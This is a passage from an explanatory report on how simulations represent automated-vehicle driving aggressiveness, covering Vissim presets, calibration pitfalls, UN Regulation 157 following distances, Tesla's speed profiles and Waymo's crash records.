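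Even a modeller who had the software would have to choose a maker arbitrarily. Sukennik and colleagues expected automated cars to differ so much that no exact value would suit them all. They therefore cared most about which direction each setting should move from the human default, and advised modellers to define several classes of vehicle with different values. On this view, real cars will fall between a cautious style and an aggressive one. Zhao and Yu found support for the expectation that automated cars differ widely. In recordings from three datasets, two automated cars could differ from each other more than the average automated car differed from the average human driver.

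A range of presets is useful only if real cars fall within it, and the only cars that CoEXist measured had standstill distances outside the range. The approach also assumes that an intermediate car's outcome lies between those of the two extremes, but conflict counts need not follow that pattern. In the first Ankara layout, full fleets of cautious and aggressive cars had almost the same number of conflicts, while a full fleet of normal cars had about 30% fewer. Simulating only the two extremes would have suggested that the setting had little effect on conflicts.

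Zeidler and colleagues also point out that results from a well-known model are easy to reproduce. Other researchers can rerun any study that lists the model's settings, whereas only the manufacturer can rerun a study that uses its own software.

### What ten settings cannot represent

Critics object that Wiedemann built the limits of human perception into his model, whereas an automated car does not judge speed from the apparent size of the vehicle ahead. PTV Group responded by making the human limits optional. Without them, the simulated driver perceives perfectly and holds a steady distance.

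Turning the variation off may remove too much, because a simulated car then always stops at exactly CC0, whereas the Helmond cars' standstill distances varied by about a metre. Zhao and Yu measured how irregularly each car's acceleration changes, which they interpret as uncertainty in its driving. In recordings from Ohio, most human drivers scored 0.7 or less and most automated cars 0.8 or more, while in a European dataset both groups averaged about 0.7. The score is a ratio and does not measure the size of the fluctuations. Even so, it does not support the assumption that commercial automated cars drive with perfect regularity, and that assumption accounts for some of the reduction in conflicts under the presets.

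The retuned model also omits errors and delays that occur in driving software. It does not misjudge distances, lose track of a vehicle or predict wrongly, as Autoware.Universe did when it stopped in the middle of a left turn. It has no delay before the car responds when the vehicle ahead pulls away. Zeidler and colleagues proposed adding this delay, which Vissim already had for the first car at a traffic light. Sukennik and colleagues accepted that simulating unusual driving logics and cooperation between vehicles may require the real algorithm.

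Leaving an automated vehicle's errors out of a model can bias a comparison between two settings even if the errors are equally common under both, because the same error does more harm at a shorter gap. Suppose that software normally reacts in 0.5 seconds but occasionally detects a braking leader late and takes 1.2 seconds. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s and brake equally hard to a stop, a follower with a 1.5-second time gap stops behind the leader, while one with a 0.9-second gap hits it. A model without such lapses shows neither the crash nor the near-miss, so it makes short time gaps look better than they are. The U.S. Department of Transportation's argument that simulated conflicts need only show relative differences between road designs therefore does not justify leaving these errors out when comparing settings.

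Wiedemann's rule that a driver always tries to restore a safe distance similarly excludes many failures before the simulation starts. This is not a strong objection to his model in particular, because cruise control software also aims for a set distance. So does the Intelligent Driver Model, which many researchers use instead of Wiedemann's and which brakes harder the further a car is inside its desired gap. Changing the formula alone would therefore leave out the same failures.

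The objection that has received the weakest reply is that studies often don't justify their parameter values. Zeidler and colleagues wrote in 2018 that studies rarely explained the source of their assumptions and seldom tested general models of automated cars against data. Published time gaps behind a human driver ranged from one to two seconds, and forecasts of the maximum gain in motorway capacity ranged from 40% to 300%. Eight years later, *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* still describes fixed, assumed or borrowed parameters as common practice. The Helmond paper offered measured values to use instead, but the three junction studies (Dubai, Ankara, and Azam and colleagues) all gave their aggressive cars the assumed 0.6-second time gap.

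### Tuning that goes unrecorded

Researchers who simulate mixed traffic have to calibrate the simulated human drivers as well as the automated cars. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation*, a working paper by Hickert, Samaei and colleagues (2026), examines how well such calibration works on highways. It does not test models of automated vehicles or count conflicts, and its experiments use SUMO rather than Vissim.

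Calibration by hand is slow. Hickert and colleagues cite an estimate that collecting data for, building and calibrating one freeway model takes 180 to 4,500 working hours. Many researchers therefore use algorithms to search for the best parameters. Hickert and colleagues argue that the process is still largely manual, because people choose which parameters to adjust, set the permitted ranges and tune the starting conditions, and they rarely document any of it. A reader therefore cannot tell whether a good fit came from the algorithm or from the person using it.

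In their experiments, a 10% change in a parameter that calibration studies usually leave out, such as the simulation's time step, could more than double the error in the simulated speeds. Two researchers who apply the same published method can therefore get very different results if their undocumented choices differ.

Hickert and colleagues also compared several methods on a 1.3-kilometre road with a slip road. With SUMO's default settings, simulated speeds were off by 40% on average. Adjusting car-following and lane-changing together reduced the error to 5%. Fitting only the car-following model, using the tracks of individual vehicles, reduced the error only to 33% and made the vehicle counts slightly worse than with the defaults. A model that closely reproduces individual drivers can therefore still get the speeds and counts of the overall traffic wrong.

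Every method Hickert and colleagues tested failed to adequately reproduce stop-and-go waves on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 in Tennessee. This probably affects conflict counts, although they did not measure the effect. Each driver in such a wave has to brake for the one ahead, which is when a short time gap is most dangerous. If the waves die out in a simulation, an aggressive car has fewer chances to come into conflict with other cars.

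Studies of aggressiveness would be easier to judge if they reported the time step, the warm-up period before counting starts and any manual changes, as well as CC0 to CC9. In Ankara, for instance, manual changes to the lanes and the lane-changing rules removed most of the conflicts among human drivers.

### Fitting a simple model to recorded cars

One alternative is to measure automated cars on the road and fit a model to each. Zhao and Yu did this with five parameters. In their model, a car's acceleration is

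(desired speed − speed) / τ + β × (leader's speed − speed)

where the desired speed is (gap − s₀) / T, limited to between zero and the car's free-flow speed. Here s₀ is the minimum gap, T is a time gap, τ is how slowly the car adapts to its desired speed, and β is how strongly it reacts to a difference in speed. The automated cars came from recordings made in the United States and Europe and included a Tesla Model 3, a BMW X5 and a Lincoln MKZ, all using adaptive cruise control.

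Zhao and Yu report gap errors below 10% for the automated cars, but they calculate the error by dividing the sum of the squared errors by the sum of the squared gaps. The typical error is the square root of that figure, so a reported 10% means about 32% of the gap and a reported 2% means about 14%. At 100 km/h with a gap of 26 metres, 32% is about 8 metres. Vissim's normal and aggressive presets differ by about 9 metres at that speed when the aggressive car keeps its 0.6-second gap. A fit with an error near the upper end of the range could therefore hardly show which preset a real car resembles.

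The fitted values challenge the presets' assumption that automated cars detect smaller speed differences than people do. β was below 1 for most of the recorded automated cars and above 1 for most human drivers, so the automated cars generally reacted less strongly to a slowing leader. If the leader is 2 m/s slower, the speed difference makes a car with β = 0.5 brake at 1 m/s² and one with β = 2 brake at 4 m/s². Some automated cars also had minimum gaps of 15 to 20 metres, compared with less than 5 metres for most people, though 20 metres was the largest value the fitting allowed.

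Part of the contrast may come from the roads, since the 40 human drivers circled an 800-metre ring in an experiment while the automated cars drove in ordinary traffic. The method also covers only car-following, so it supplies no values for merging or lane changes, where the presets need them most.

### Parameters that depend on the traffic

The work behind *Understanding traffic flow evolution*, published in November 2026, goes further by letting parameters vary with the situation. Its basis is the Intelligent Driver Model, in which acceleration is

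a × [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s\* / s)²]

with s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap, s\* the desired gap and Δv the closing speed. The parameters a and b are the maximum acceleration and the comfortable braking rate, and δ controls how acceleration fades as the car nears its desired speed. The researchers cut recorded traffic into more than ten million four-second segments and fitted the parameters to each one. They then trained a neural network to generate parameters for a given speed, acceleration, speed difference and time gap, separately for each pairing of a human or automated leader with a human or automated follower.

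With generated parameters, the simulated gap was off by 0.75 metres on average over two seconds. Fitting the parameters directly to each segment reduced this to 0.41 metres. In four example runs of 40 seconds, the errors were 1.7 to 2.5 metres. These errors are small compared with the differences between the presets, but they come from ordinary driving, not near-misses.

The automated cars kept longer time gaps than human drivers at 36 km/h and shorter ones at 72 and 108 km/h. The normal preset cannot reproduce this reversal because it aims for the same distance as an average human driver at every speed. Some of the reversal may be due to where the data were collected, since the high-speed recordings of automated cars were made largely on highways.

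The recorded cars also passed disturbances on. In simulated lines of 100 vehicles at 36 km/h, with many automated cars grouped together, a slow swing in the leader's speed could grow to about 3.5 times its size by the end of the line. An average growth of only 1.3% per vehicle is enough to produce this. The study does not count conflicts, but larger speed swings mean harder braking towards the back of the line.

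However, the model covers only a single lane, so it has no cut-ins, and it keeps each car's parameters fixed throughout a simulation, even if traffic changes from free flow to a jam. The parameters also depend on where the driving was recorded. Fitted braking rates for human drivers formed two groups, one from highway recordings and one from city and suburban streets.

A model trained on recorded cars has a more basic limitation for studying aggressiveness, because it reproduces the settings those cars had. To simulate half the time gap, a researcher has to change a parameter by hand, and the changed car's behavior is again an assumption. Wiedemann's model is easy to retune this way, which explains much of its appeal, but no recording can confirm how a car behaves at a setting that nobody has driven.

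### Connecting the real software

Running actual driving software inside the traffic simulation avoids this problem, because an engineer can change the setting in the software and the simulation includes the car's delays and errors. Companies do this with their own systems. Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A simulation platform calibration method for automated vehicle evaluation*, report that simulation accounts for 99% of the miles Waymo uses to evaluate its driver. Researchers outside the companies mostly have open software such as Autoware.Universe, which crashes far more often than people do and is a poor substitute for a commercial system.

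The method also takes a lot of computing. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which one automated vehicle needed 0.035 to 0.9 seconds of computing for each 0.1-second simulation step. An hour of traffic has 36,000 steps, so each vehicle adds between 21 minutes and 9 hours. With 100 automated vehicles on one processor, simulating the hour would take at least 35 hours. Postigo and colleagues ran 7,420 simulations to compare mixes of driving styles. At 35 hours each, those would take about 30 years of processor time, although running them in parallel would shorten the wait.

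CoEXist tested the VEDECOM software in a simpler setup, with one automated car following one leader. The car ignored Vissim's traffic lights and stop signs and responded only to the vehicle ahead. This is enough to check a car-following model, but not to find out how an aggressiveness setting affects conflicts on a busy road.

### Calibrating vehicles and traffic together

Simulations that use the real software still need to model the surrounding vehicles realistically. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a 20% error in reproducing interactions between vehicles led to an error of up to 135% in the safety evaluation, while a 27% error distorted measures of traffic mobility by up to 31%. If those figures hold more widely, a simulation accurate enough to estimate travel times can still be very inaccurate on conflicts.

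Their own method, from December 2025, tunes the surrounding traffic in two stages. It first adjusts how many vehicles enter the road until the automated car's average speed and the density around it match a recording. It then tests which driver parameters most affect how vehicles interact and optimises those with a genetic algorithm. The targets are average following gaps, average distances at lane changes and the number of times another driver cuts in.

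Hu and colleagues tested the method in Vissim on about 10 kilometres of expressway in Changchun, China. They compared it with an uncalibrated model and with an existing method that matches only the overall flow. They report improvements of 83.5% in reproducing interactions, 51.9% across vehicle and traffic measures together, and 76.8% in efficiency.

The recording came from one automated car over half an hour, so it contains few cut-ins and perhaps no near-misses. The calibration targets are mostly averages, but conflicts come from rare extremes, and two simulations can have the same average gap even if one has far more dangerously short gaps. Hu and colleagues describe the process as fully automated, but a researcher still has to choose the parameter ranges, the number of parameters to keep and the accuracy at which to stop. Hickert and colleagues did not test this method, but their criticism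 of hidden choices applies to these decisions, and publishing them with the results would largely address it.

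## Aggressiveness settings in vehicles on the road and what crash records show

In Vissim, a modeller sets an automated vehicle's following time to 0.7 or 0.9 seconds. Vehicles on the road rarely have such simple settings. Their driving style comes from trade-offs in the planning software and from profiles the driver can choose, and some systems add hard limits that override both.

### Trade-offs in the planning software

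A common kind of planner generates many possible paths for the next few seconds and scores each one by adding up penalties for lost time, discomfort, closeness to other road users and the braking that the path would force on them. Engineers set the weight of each penalty, and the vehicle takes the path with the lowest total.

Suppose the software adds 1 penalty point for each second of waiting and 3 points for each m/s² of braking that a merge forces on the driver behind. A merge that makes this driver brake at 2 m/s² adds 6 points. The vehicle will wait if the software predicts a clear space within 4 seconds, but it will merge if the wait would be 8 seconds. If the engineers halve the penalty for forced braking, the merge adds only 3 points and the vehicle merges immediately in both cases.

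Such a vehicle has no fixed accepted gap. With the same weights, it can wait for a large gap in light traffic and accept a small one in heavy traffic. A Vissim vehicle becomes more likely to force others to brake as it nears the end of a slip road, but its time gap and lane-change factor do not change with waiting time.

Other systems use a neural network trained on recorded driving. Their driving style comes from the examples and from what the training rewards. Engineers can make that style more or less aggressive, but no setting specifies the time gap, so they have to measure it on the road, as an outsider would.

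### A safe distance that depends on its assumptions

A hard limit differs from a penalty because no amount of lost time can outweigh it. A well-known proposal is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. Its rule for following gives the shortest distance at which the rear car can still stop if the front car brakes as hard as anyone expects:

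minimum distance = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may be accelerating at up to a. Afterwards it brakes at b_min or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

Take two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². In half a second the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 44.1 metres to stop, while the front car needs 25. The minimum distance is

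10.25 + 44.1 − 25 = 29.4 m

or a time gap of about 1.5 seconds. At this speed Vissim's cautious preset keeps 31.5 metres and passes. The normal preset keeps 19.5 metres and the aggressive one 15 to 19, so both fail. Without the last term, which credits the front car with its own braking distance, the minimum would be 54.4 metres. That is the brick-wall assumption with a reaction time added.

Developers choose the formula's parameter values. If they set b_min, the rear car's assumed braking, to 7 m/s² instead of 5, the minimum following distance falls to 16.8 metres. The normal preset then passes, and so does the aggressive preset when it follows a human driver. Two companies can therefore enforce the same rule and follow at very different distances. This makes b_min an aggressiveness setting too, though a less visible one than CC1.

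### The legal minimum in UN Regulation 157

In the countries that apply it, UN Regulation 157 limits the speed of automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car at Level 3 on motorway-like roads. The first version, from 2020, set the maximum at 60 km/h, and a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 km/h.

Up to 60 km/h, the regulation prescribes a time gap that grows with speed, from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. The distance is never less than 2 metres. The table compares the prescribed gap with CoEXist's 2020 values for the presets.

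| Speed | Regulation 157 minimum | Cautious | Normal | Aggressive, behind a human driver | Aggressive, behind an automated vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 6.7 m | 9.8 m | 6.5 m | 6.0 m | 4.9 m |
| 40 km/h | 15.6 m | 18.2 m | 11.5 m | 11.0 m | 8.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 22.3 m | 14.0 m | 13.5 m | 10.7 m |
| 60 km/h | 26.7 m | 26.5 m | 16.5 m | 16.0 m | 12.7 m |

At 40 km/h and above, the normal preset keeps only 60 to 75% of the following distance that the regulation requires. Even the cautious preset falls 20 centimetres short at 60 km/h. A Level 3 car on a congested European motorway must therefore keep roughly the same distance as the cautious preset, and the regulation forbids cars that drive like the normal or aggressive preset in simulations of this traffic.

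Above 60 km/h, the regulation leaves the following distance to each country's traffic rules. German drivers learn to keep a distance in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, which is 50 metres at 100 km/h. Fines at that speed begin below 25 metres, so the normal preset, at 26.5 metres, would just avoid one, but the aggressive preset, at 20.4 metres behind another automated vehicle, would not.

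A car that cuts in can leave the system with less than the minimum distance. The system must then restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The regulation also defines which cut-ins it must survive. If the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

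The regulation's limit has the same form as the shortest safe time to collision for a follower that reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the limit is 1.2 seconds. SSAM's threshold is 1.5 seconds, so it would count as conflicts some encounters that the regulation expects a system to handle.

Regulation 157 does not cover Waymo's taxis in American cities, because the United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. It also does not cover Level 2 systems, in which the driver remains responsible for the following distance.

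### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla sells the best-known example of a driving style that the driver can choose. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads, but it is a Level 2 system, so a person has to watch it constantly. In October 2025 Tesla added a slow profile called Sloth and, a week later, a fast one called Mad Max, according to Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits*. Tesla had also used the name Mad Max in 2018, for a setting that made its older Autopilot change lanes more boldly.

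Tesla's owner's manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, describes five profiles:

| Profile | What changes |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Drives below the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry, with more frequent lane changes |

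According to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), more assertive profiles also have higher maximum speeds. The software works out the speed from the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic. Drivers used to set an exact allowance above the limit with the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which now switches between profiles.

Neither the manual nor the notes mention a change in following distance, but an older set of profiles did change it. InsideEVs reported that version 10.3 of the software let drivers choose between Chill, Average and Assertive, and that Chill kept a larger following distance and made fewer lane changes to gain speed. The profiles also controlled whether the car rolled through stop signs.

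Tesla's idea of aggressiveness is almost the reverse of CoEXist's. Tesla's current profiles vary speed, which the Vissim presets barely change, and the frequency of lane changes. We can therefore learn very little about Tesla's Mad Max profile from simulations of Vissim's aggressive preset. To imitate Mad Max, a modeller would have to raise the desired speed and make optional lane changes more frequent before changing the time gap.

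*Tesla's FSD 'Mad Max Mode' Will Ignore Speed Limits, Sense*, from The Autopian, describes a video in which a car using the Mad Max profile reached 82 mph where the limit was 55. Braking at 7.5 m/s², a car needs about 90 metres to stop from 82 mph and about 40 metres from 55 mph. Electrek reported that within a day of the release, users had seen cars in Mad Max roll through stop signs and exceed the limit by more than 15 mph. These isolated sightings by enthusiasts and critics don't show how a typical car in this mode drives.

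*特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, an August 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported that the profiles' behavior also changes between software updates, sometimes by a lot. Some owners complained that Standard was too fast, while others found Mad Max driving below the speed limit. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, indicated that the company had no plans to bring back a driver-set maximum speed. Comparisons of the profiles therefore need to record the software version as well as the profile's name.

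### What the US regulator asked

Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that on 24 October 2025 the regulator, NHTSA, said it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about the mode. NHTSA added that "the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the vehicle". Tesla did not immediately answer a request for comment from Reuters, whose reporter Shepardson wrote that the company instead reposted a message praising the mode for weaving "through traffic at an incredible pace".

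NHTSA had already opened a larger investigation on 7 October, before Mad Max came out, described in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). It covers about 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports concern cars that drove through red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six crashes the car had entered an intersection against a red light, at least sometimes after coming to a complete stop. These look like cases where the software misperceived the road or failed to act on what it had detected, and it is not obvious that a gentler profile would prevent them.

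NHTSA followed up on 3 December by sending Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which does not mention speed profiles. Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to answer. Electrek (2026) reported that two extensions moved the deadline for crash data to 9 March. The investigation was still open in March, when NHTSA upgraded a separate investigation into crashes in poor visibility. No recall or published finding about Mad Max appears to have followed.

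On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The opening document, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (NHTSA, 2026), lists four incidents and no crashes, and estimates the fleet at 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA must decide within 120 days whether to take up such a petition, so its answer is due by about 21 January 2027, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026). The petition does not concern Tesla's profiles, but speed is what those profiles change most openly.

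### Waymo becomes "confidently assertive"

Waymo itself sets the driving style of its driverless taxis and changes it through software updates. For years the cars were known for being polite. Bindley, who covered the change in their driving for the Wall Street Journal, told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and a human driver reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo would always let the human go first.

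In 2025, Waymo product director Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that Waymo could not have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change. For example, Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get past a delivery truck blocking the lane, as a human driver would.

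This is the argument from the simulated slip road, where a car that waits for a perfect gap blocks everyone behind it. It also fits the evidence that human drivers misjudge cautious cars or push in ahead of them. But Ludwick gave no measurements of how much disruption the old style caused or the new one removed.

People inside and outside the cars complained. A driver in San Francisco saw two Waymos change lanes at the same time in a tunnel. At a crosswalk, a Waymo started to accelerate just after a pedestrian had cleared its front. One regular passenger was happier to take the cars downtown than before, but said they sometimes passed closer to other vehicles than a person would. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them. Waymo says it designs the cars to follow the rules of the road and stop fully at stop signs.

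Most of these accounts concern turn-taking, lane changes and how promptly the car sets off, and none gives a time gap. In Vissim's terms, Waymo seems to have changed gap acceptance and acceleration, but perhaps not CC1. The shift also makes some of the research on how people react to automated cars out of date. Rahmani and colleagues took many of their stop-sign encounters from Waymo's public motion dataset, which came out in 2021 and so shows the older, more deferential style.

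### How often other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind

In a large share of recorded crashes involving automated cars, a human driver hit the automated car from behind. This is consistent with the idea that caution surprises the driver behind, but a large share does not mean that such crashes happen often.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over nearly 50 million miles to December 2024. Companies must report even trivial contact to the regulator, but human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. Only 22% of the crashes involving Level 4 vehicles clearly or possibly met that test.

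On this basis, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often and were hit from behind 40% less often. The study period ended before most of the reported complaints about assertive driving, so these figures mostly reflect Waymo's earlier, more cautious driving. They are evidence against the claim that cautious automated cars are prone to being hit from behind, at least on the roads where Waymo drove.

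Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covered a later period, from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026, and counted 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, or 62%, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Because this is a share of crashes rather than a crash rate, it does not by itself contradict the 40% lower rate or show a sharp deterioration.

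Waymo's cars can be hit from behind in a larger share of their crashes than human drivers are, even if they are hit from behind less often. Suppose human drivers have 500 crashes over some distance. They are hit from behind in 100, hit someone else from behind in another 100, and the remaining 300 are of other kinds. By the IIHS percentages, Waymo's cars would have 160 crashes over the same distance, hitting someone from behind in 9 and being hit from behind in 60. Being hit from behind would then make up nearly 38% of Waymo's crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers, although it would happen 40% less often, because the other crashes would have fallen even more.

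Understanding AI counted only the more serious crashes, so its 62% and the 38% in this example measure different things. But the same mechanism appears in Waymo's published figures. Waymo compares the crashes on its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with the number that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer that set off an airbag and 82% fewer with any injury. The table gives the injury crashes for five of Waymo's nine crash groups, and the last row covers all nine. The totals are calculated from the company's rates per million miles.

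| Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Sideways contact between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All types | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's crashes and 17% of human drivers' crashes, even though Waymo has about half as many of them. Their share is higher for Waymo because it has almost no crashes at intersections.

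The front-to-rear row combines cars that hit another vehicle with cars that were hit. Waymo's benchmark counts vehicles, and a simple rear-end crash involves one of each, so about 85 of the 169 expected cases should be vehicles that were struck. The crashes that Understanding AI reviewed suggest that nearly all of Waymo's 88 cases were of this kind. If so, other drivers injured someone by hitting a Waymo from behind about as often as they do by hitting a human-driven car, and the 48% reduction would come almost entirely from Waymo's cars not running into others.

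This estimate is less favourable to Waymo than the 40% reduction that Teoh and colleagues found, and several differences could explain the gap. Teoh and colleagues included crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period. Waymo's count also includes any alleged injury, while the human benchmark starts from police reports and is adjusted upward for unreported injury crashes. If that adjustment is too small, the benchmark is too low. The evidence that automated cars rarely hit the vehicle ahead is much stronger than the evidence that they are hit from behind less often.

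### Which of these crashes a setting could change

Of the 48 rear-end crashes, 24 happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Following distance and merging rules are unlikely to change how often that happens, although braking late and hard for a light could make it more frequent. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, and 6 involved a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. These 19 are the most likely to depend on driving style, because the warning the driver behind gets depends on how abruptly the car slows and how readily it yields. Four more happened after a Waymo stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger, and one happened when a fast-moving car hit a line of stopped vehicles.

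Kai Williams and a colleague at Understanding AI concluded that when Waymo's cars did contribute to a crash, the mistake was almost always excessive caution. In a couple of cases, the car may have braked for something that wasn't there, such as an emergency vehicle it had wrongly detected. These crashes happened after Waymo's cars reportedly began driving more assertively. The cars could apparently be bolder at four-way stops and still be too quick to stop in the wrong place, so a single scale from cautious to aggressive cannot describe how they drive.

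One crash resembles the case of the timid car on the slip road. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After more than two minutes, an SUV joining the freeway tried to pass it too and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers reported back pain.

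The crash on US 101 is missing from Waymo's 271.3 million-mile comparison with human drivers for two reasons. The comparison leaves out freeways, and it includes only crashes in which the Waymo itself made contact, whereas nothing touched the Waymo in this one. The company uses the contact rule because police data count human-driven vehicles that way. The rule treats Waymo and human drivers alike, but it omits crashes that a hesitant car causes between other vehicles. SSAM, by contrast, would record a conflict between the SUV and the truck like any other.

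California's ban on driverless freeway driving in November 2026 concerned construction zones. No car-following parameter describes a failure to find the way through a closed or rerouted lane, which is a different task from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead.

### Why the records do not isolate a setting

Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes barely changed as its driving became more assertive. The company reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers through December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. More than half of its driverless miles were driven after September 2025, so a large increase in crashes after the change should have shown up in these figures.

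The crash data could easily hide a smaller effect, because Waymo made the change through a series of updates and pools all software releases in its analysis. It does so because dividing the miles would weaken the statistics. Waymo also changed where it drove. Waymo (2026) described a unified service area around San Francisco Bay, new airport trips and the first significant results from Atlanta since its previous analysis. Based on the company's totals, human drivers would have had about 3.9 injury crashes per million miles on the roads Waymo used through March 2026, but about 3.1 on the miles it added between April and June. Unless Waymo revised its method in between, its cars had moved towards places where people crash less.

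The percentage reduction in crashes relative to human drivers also depends on location. Waymo has similar rates of injury crashes in San Francisco (0.67 per million miles) and Phoenix (0.56), but the benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. If Waymo had made its cars more assertive while expanding in San Francisco, its overall reduction could have grown even if the new driving style did nothing for safety.

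Waymo's crash record also covers different roads from much of the simulation work on following distance, which concerns motorways, where speeds are high and merging is frequent. Waymo compares only surface streets because it has too few motorway miles for a separate analysis, so we can't yet tell from its record whether a time gap of 0.9 seconds is better than 1.5 seconds at 100 km/h.

Even with everything else fixed, there are few crashes to compare. Waymo had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 3.1 million miles. Estimating a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events, so measuring this one for a single setting would take nearly 300 million miles, more than the fleet has driven in its history. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in June 2026, that is almost a year and a half for each setting. A company could get an answer sooner by giving half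 of its cars a different setting, in the same cities and months, and counting how often the drivers behind them brake hard.

Tesla's profiles come closest to such a trial, because cars with identical software drive the same roads under different settings. However, drivers choose the profile, and someone who picks Mad Max may also supervise less carefully or use it on emptier roads. Researchers could partly correct for that if they had crashes and miles for each profile. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for miles by month and by whether the system was engaged, but not by profile. For each incident, it asked for the software version, the location and the warnings given, but not the profile, though the vehicle logs that Tesla had to hand over may record it.
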